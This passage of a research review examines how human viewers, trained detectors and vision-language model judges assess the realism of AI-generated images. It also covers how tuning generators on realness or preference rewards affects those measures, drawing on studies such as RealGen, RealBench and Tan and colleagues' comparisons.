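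This harm differs from deception about a picture's origin. Nightingale and Farid worry about fake profiles, fraud, and people dismissing genuine recordings as fakes. A generator that matched real data perfectly would be at least as dangerous in those ways. Someone could therefore think undetectable fakes are a serious problem but see no fault in the shift itself, or the reverse.

It is also unclear what it means for viewers not to mind. They often rate the same work lower after learning that a machine made it, so they seem to mind something, but the lower rating cannot be a reaction to unnatural features because the work has not changed. To find out whether people object to a narrow range of faces, a study would have to show them that range, for example 50 portraits from the generator next to 50 photographs, because someone who liked each portrait separately might dislike them as a collection.

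The case for ignoring the shift is strongest for illustration and fantasy, where photographs are the wrong comparison. A developer tuning a generator for children's books would learn nothing useful from the fact that viewers could tell its dragons from photographs. The test could instead use illustrations by human artists as the real items, as the art studies did. The detection rate would then measure how well viewers could tell the generated illustrations from the human ones.

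In that version of the test, viewers may judge the idea behind a picture and ignore how it looks. Some of Gajewska's students called a portrait of a dog as an astronaut chaotic and attributed it to a machine, while others called the combination creative and attributed it to a person. Exactly half of the students chose correctly in that pair. To test a generator's style, researchers would need human and generated illustrations of the same subject, so that viewers could not base their guesses on how strange the idea was.

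## Machine detectors and model judges in place of people

Human realness tests are too slow for reward tuning, which needs a score for every picture the generator makes. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned a generator for 1,000 rounds with 16 pictures for each prompt. Even with one prompt per round, that is 16,000 pictures, while HYPE's untimed test collects only 3,000 answers per generator. Each round also has to wait for the scores from the one before.

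Developers therefore use programs in place of viewers. Some use a detector, which learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a picture is real. Others use a model judge, a general-purpose vision-language model such as GPT-5 that answers a written question about a picture or chooses between two pictures.

### Different cues and different cut-offs

People rely more on meaning and physics than on fine pixel detail, according to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026). Many detectors instead rely on faint pixel patterns that generators leave behind, so compression or changes too small for a person to notice can make them fail. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors, three of which depended on fine detail. The 106 images that the combination misclassified, out of 2,000, had a median file size of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with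 0.36 for the rest.

*AI-Generated Images* (2026) cites an accuracy of 61% for people and describes the best detectors as far better. But detectors can fail badly on generators they were not trained on. Tan and colleagues also tested three specialised detectors and four general models on their pictures of legal evidence. UnivFD, which dates from 2023, well before the generators in the test, caught none of the 1,200 generated pictures. The best of the specialised detectors, ViT-Det, caught 9%.

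| Judge | Real called real | Fakes caught | Correct order in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 58% | 81% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 32% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL | 100% | 32% | 61% |

The four models never labelled a photograph as generated, but they missed between 42% and 68% of the generated pictures. Much of this is response bias toward answering "real". For the last column, Tan and colleagues combined each answer with the stated confidence and calculated how often a generated picture ranked as more synthetic than a real one, which is roughly what a 2AFC test would measure. GPT-5.1 caught half as many fakes as people did but ordered pairs correctly more often than they did. A model that misses many fakes when judging single pictures may therefore still be a reasonable judge of pairs.

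People and models also make different mistakes. All four models accepted as real a generated picture of burnt toast with fresh diced tomatoes, but one participant rejected it because nobody would put burnt food on a plate with good tomatoes. Across all the images, one model's correct answers correlated with another's at 0.66 to 0.84, but with people's at only 0.26 to 0.34. Noise explains part of the gap, since each generated picture in this comparison had fewer than two human answers on average.

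All four models missed the same 38.8% of the generated pictures. If their errors were independent, that share would be only 9.9%. Most of the gap exists because some generators are hard for every model. Even if the models' errors were independent within each generator's pictures, all four would still miss the same 29% or so.

### Text that fooled people but not machines

Making generated text more convincing to people can make it easier for a machine to detect. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues found this with GPT-2, an early language model, in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019). They had it choose each word from the 40 most likely words, from the most likely words that together had a 96% probability, or from all words. For each method, they trained a classifier on up to 250,000 generated texts and an equal number of human-written ones.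 University students who had worked through ten examples also judged whether excerpts were human-written or generated.

| How GPT-2 chose each word | Students correct | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| From the 40 most likely | 64% | 88% |
| From the top 96% of probability | 77% | 81% |
| Without restriction | 71% | 79% |

Restricting GPT-2 to likely words prevents the odd choices that turn into nonsense, which people notice. It also makes common words far too frequent, which people miss but a classifier can detect. When GPT-2 was limited to the 40 likeliest words at each step, the 500 most common words made up 80% of its choices at the start of a text. In human texts, at least 1,100 words made up the same share. Lowering a language model's temperature produced a similar trade-off in the HUSE experiments.

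The students' results are less certain than the classifier's because the students gave 475 answers in total, only about 80 of them on generated text from each method. The difference between 64% and 71% could therefore be chance, though the difference between 64% and 77% is less likely to be.

The classifiers were also poor at detecting text from a method they had not seen. One trained on unrestricted text was right 82% of the time on such text but only 48% on text with the 40-word limit. Similarly, a detector that has learned to recognise a base image model's pictures may miss those of the tuned version, and the developer could mistake this for an improvement in realism.

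*ReMoDetect* (2024) found that a reward model could distinguish the text of preference-tuned language models from human writing without extra training. This supports the idea that a reward score can help identify text from a generator tuned on a similar reward.

No image study appears to show the same reversal across generators. In Tan and colleagues' study, people and models both caught the fewest fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and the most from Qwen-Image-Plus. But those models, unlike Ippolito and colleagues' classifiers, had no special training on each generator. The closest image counterpart is a study that changed one generator with different rewards and measured it with both a detector and a model judge.

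### RealGen and RealBench

*RealGen* describes tuning FLUX.1-dev on detectors' scores to make its pictures look more like photographs. The reward combines three scores. One comes from Forensic-Chat, a vision-language model that looks for visible faults such as greasy skin. Another is from OmniAID, which responds to faint patterns in the pixels. The third measures how well the picture matches the prompt, because the generator could otherwise make more realistic pictures by ignoring difficult requests. The project also trained a small language model to rewrite short prompts, and this model learned to add imperfections and phrases such as "shot on iPhone".

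The same researchers built a benchmark, RealBench, from 1,000 real photographs and their captions. The generator makes a picture for a caption, and GPT-5 chooses which looks more realistic, this picture or a real one with similar content. This is close to a 2AFC realness test with GPT-5 as the only viewer. The generator's win rate corresponds to GPT-5's error rate, so 50% would be chance.

The table also includes two scores for single pictures, with higher scores meaning more realistic. GPT-5 gives one score, under strict instructions to check places where faults are common. Effort, a detector that was not used in the reward, gives the other.

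| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Win rate against real images | GPT-5's d′ in pairs | GPT-5's single-picture score | Effort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 12.6% | 1.6 | 43.0 | 14.9 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 23.0% | 1.0 | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| Tuned on HPSv2.1 | 19.1% | 1.2 | 39.0 | 11.5 |
| Tuned on detectors | 43.4% | 0.2 | 92.8 | 31.7 |
| Tuned on detectors, with rewritten prompts | 50.2% | 0.0 | 96.7 | 38.4 |

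With rewritten prompts, GPT-5 chose RealGen's pictures as often as the photographs, but it may still have been able to tell them apart. It would also average 50% if it reliably chose the photograph in half of the pairs and the generated picture in the other half. The question was also which picture looked more realistic, and a judge could choose a convincing fake even after identifying the other picture as the photograph.

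### Why preference tuning seemed to improve realism

Surprisingly, tuning on preference rewards also raised the win rate. PickScore nearly doubled it and HPS raised it by half, yet the human annotators in the SRPO study found FLUX.1-dev less realistic after two of the three standard ways of tuning it on HPS. The PickScore result is unlikely to be due to chance, because the rise would be more than three standard errors even if GPT-5 had compared only 300 pictures from each version with photographs.

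The choice of judge and the question it was asked probably explain part of the conflict. GPT-5 scored the HPS version below the untuned model when it examined single pictures for faults, and Effort scored both preference-tuned versions below the untuned model. RealGen describes the preference-tuned pictures as leaning towards cartoonish or artistic styles, with portraits that were still oily. When GPT-5 compares two pictures, it may treat crisp detail or good lighting as a sign of realism.

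This is also the closest image parallel to the text result, because the preference-tuned pictures did better in pairwise comparisons but worse with a detector. However, GPT-5 judged the comparisons instead of people, and the detector's scores fell by only two to three points.

A glossy generated portrait may also stand out less in RealBench, because its real images came from the internet and from free photography sites, including Pixabay and Pexels, where polished pictures are common. All of RealBench's captions describe photographs, while most of the prompts in the SRPO study do not.

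The tuning methods also differed. RealGen used its own variant of Flow-GRPO, a relative of DanceGRPO, for about 230 steps, after fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev on data that came mostly from real images. If the preference-tuned versions were first fine-tuned the same way, that fine-tuning could account for some of their improvement. In the SRPO study, one method raised the HPS score without changing the realism ratings, so the reward alone does not determine the result.

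Human ratings of another generator suggest caution about the PickScore result. When Mao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, people preferred the tuned model's pictures for their aesthetics but rated their image quality lower than the untuned model's. These raters did not see the broad improvement that GPT-5's win rates for FLUX.1-dev might suggest, although image quality is not the same as realism.

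The judge seems the best-supported explanation, because only it has evidence from the same generated pictures. Showing people those pictures and photographs would test this explanation directly.

### When a realness score becomes the training target

A detector can't independently check a generator that was trained to satisfy it. Forensic-Chat's score for FLUX.1-dev rose from 41 to 71 under detector tuning, but the tuning was partly meant to raise that score. The increase could mean that the generator's images became more realistic, or that it learned to produce flaws Forensic-Chat misses.

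The usual safeguard is a held-out detector, one not used in training. In RealGen, the score from one such detector, Effort, more than doubled, so the tuning did more than exploit the two detectors in the reward. However, the main results include no scores for real photographs, so they do not show how close an Effort score of 32 is to that of real images.

Effort's scores are also hard to interpret because they correlate only weakly with GPT-5's choices. Across the other 13 generators on RealBench, the rank correlation between Effort's score and the win rate against real images is only 0.23. GPT-Image-1 had the lowest Effort score, 5.7, but beat real images 34% of the time, while FLUX-Pro scored 21 and beat them only 18% of the time. The two judges may be measuring different things, so a developer can't assume that a generator that does well with one will do well with the other.

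GPT-5 had no direct role in the reward either, but it is not fully independent of the reward. For single pictures, it was instructed to look for common kinds of visible fault, and Forensic-Chat looks for similar faults. The two programs could therefore miss the same problems, even if they come from different developers.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested ten visual detectors, six vision-language models specialised in detecting fakes and eight general-purpose ones on 600 generated pictures. For 96 of the pictures (16%), at least three quarters of the models in every group failed to detect that the picture was generated. If the groups' failures were unrelated, there would have been only about 42 such pictures. A generator trained against one group could learn to make more pictures that all three groups miss.

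Held-out judges are more useful when they work differently from the judges used in the reward. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, all ten visual detectors missed the same 94 pictures, but Google's general-purpose model Gemini caught 45 of them. An eleventh visual detector might have caught far fewer.

A fixed detector that scores one picture at a time also cannot detect lost variety, because it gives a convincing portrait the same score whether the generator makes it once or a thousand times. A generator that makes flawless portraits in only one of ten equally common styles would therefore lose no reward.

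Retraining the detector alongside the generator, as in a GAN, can help. An ideal retrained detector would score each picture by the probability that it is real, p / (p + q), as the best possible observer does. In the portrait example, the overused style makes up a tenth of the real portraits (p = 0.1) and all of the generated ones (q = 1), so it would score about 0.09. Any of the nine missing styles would score 1. Unlike a fixed detector's scores, these would push the generator back towards variety.

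*AdaGen* (2026) trains its reward model in this way, against real images. It doesn't use existing measures as the reward because FID needs a large set of pictures and so can't score each one separately, and a preference reward needs costly human votes. Mao and colleagues instead start with a preference reward and use a set of reference pictures as a fixed point of comparison, retraining the reward when its average score for generated pictures rises above its average for the reference pictures.

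Even a retrained detector works from a limited number of pictures and can fail to catch a generator that produces only a narrow range of styles. GANs can lose variety even though they train against such a detector. The detector's score is also a poor measure of progress, because retraining the detector changes the scale. A score of 50% late in training means only that the generator has kept up with the current detector.

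### Which pictures set the standard

Mao and colleagues took their reference pictures from another generator, Qwen-Image, using eight for each prompt. Their method can therefore keep a generator close to Qwen-Image's style but cannot by itself bring it closer to real photographs. On RealBench, Qwen-Image beat real images only 18% of the time, and according to the RealGen paper, it often makes skin too smooth. When a generator was tuned with a reward based on these reference pictures, people preferred its aesthetics to the untuned version's in 72.4% of comparisons, but that preference is not evidence of realism.

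Real photographs also have a style. If developers use the polished pictures on free photography sites as the standard, a detector or judge may accept professional polish as normal but flag an ordinary kitchen snapshot as odd. Conversely, RealGen's rewritten prompts request imperfections, so GPT-5 might rate the resulting pictures as more realistic than a carefully edited photograph. The 50.2% win rate could therefore change if RealBench used holiday snapshots instead.

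Preference models score RealGen's pictures lower when the prompts are rewritten. HPSv2.1 fell from 31.9 to 28.2 and PickScore from 23.6 to 21.8, so a developer who optimised only for predicted preference would have turned the rewriting off, even though the win rate rose from 43.4% to 50.2%.

Realness scores are also used to train released generators. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists detection of AI-made pictures among its training rewards, along with rewards for low distortion, predicted human preference and correct lettering. Human raters found LongCat-Image more realistic than Qwen-Image but slightly less attractive. The detector may have contributed to this result, but the ratings do not show how much, because the choice of training pictures may also have contributed. The developers kept artistic images to about 0.5% of the early training data because a larger share made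 photographs less realistic.

### How far model judges agree with people

RealGen's main text refers to human evaluations in a supplement but does not report how often people agreed with GPT-5. Its results can be compared with the human grades in the SRPO study. The SRPO version of FLUX.1-dev beat real images 40.7% of the time on RealBench, against 12.6% for the untuned model, and human annotators also found it far more realistic. GPT-5's judgements therefore match people's on this large improvement, but the two appear to differ on tuning on HPS, which is the kind of change that matters most for detecting overoptimisation.

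Tan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and models on the same pictures, and found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between the two. These correlations are for single pictures, so agreement on pairs could be higher. Using several models does not solve the problem of low agreement with people, because models agree with one another much more than they agree with people.

*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), a study of facial attractiveness, found the same pattern. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, while agreement between models and people ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. These figures may not carry over to realness, which is less a matter of taste, but they show that models can agree with each other and still be far from human opinion.

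The models' explanations are also little help to a developer who wants to know what in the picture led to the answer. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its explanations used general phrases about natural textures or a lack of visible faults, compared with 14% of people's. Tan and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the explanations, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

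Developers could check a model judge against people on the specific change they want to measure. For PickScore tuning, people would see the same pairs of generated and real images that GPT-5 saw, from both the untuned and tuned versions. If people's error rates matched GPT-5's (12.6% untuned and 23.0% tuned), about 210 independent answers per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If each viewer judged 20 pairs and answers from the same viewer had a correlation of 0.05, the check would need about 410 answers from 21 people per version. A developer could repeat the check at a few points in a long tuning run and use the model judge alone for images from the points in between.
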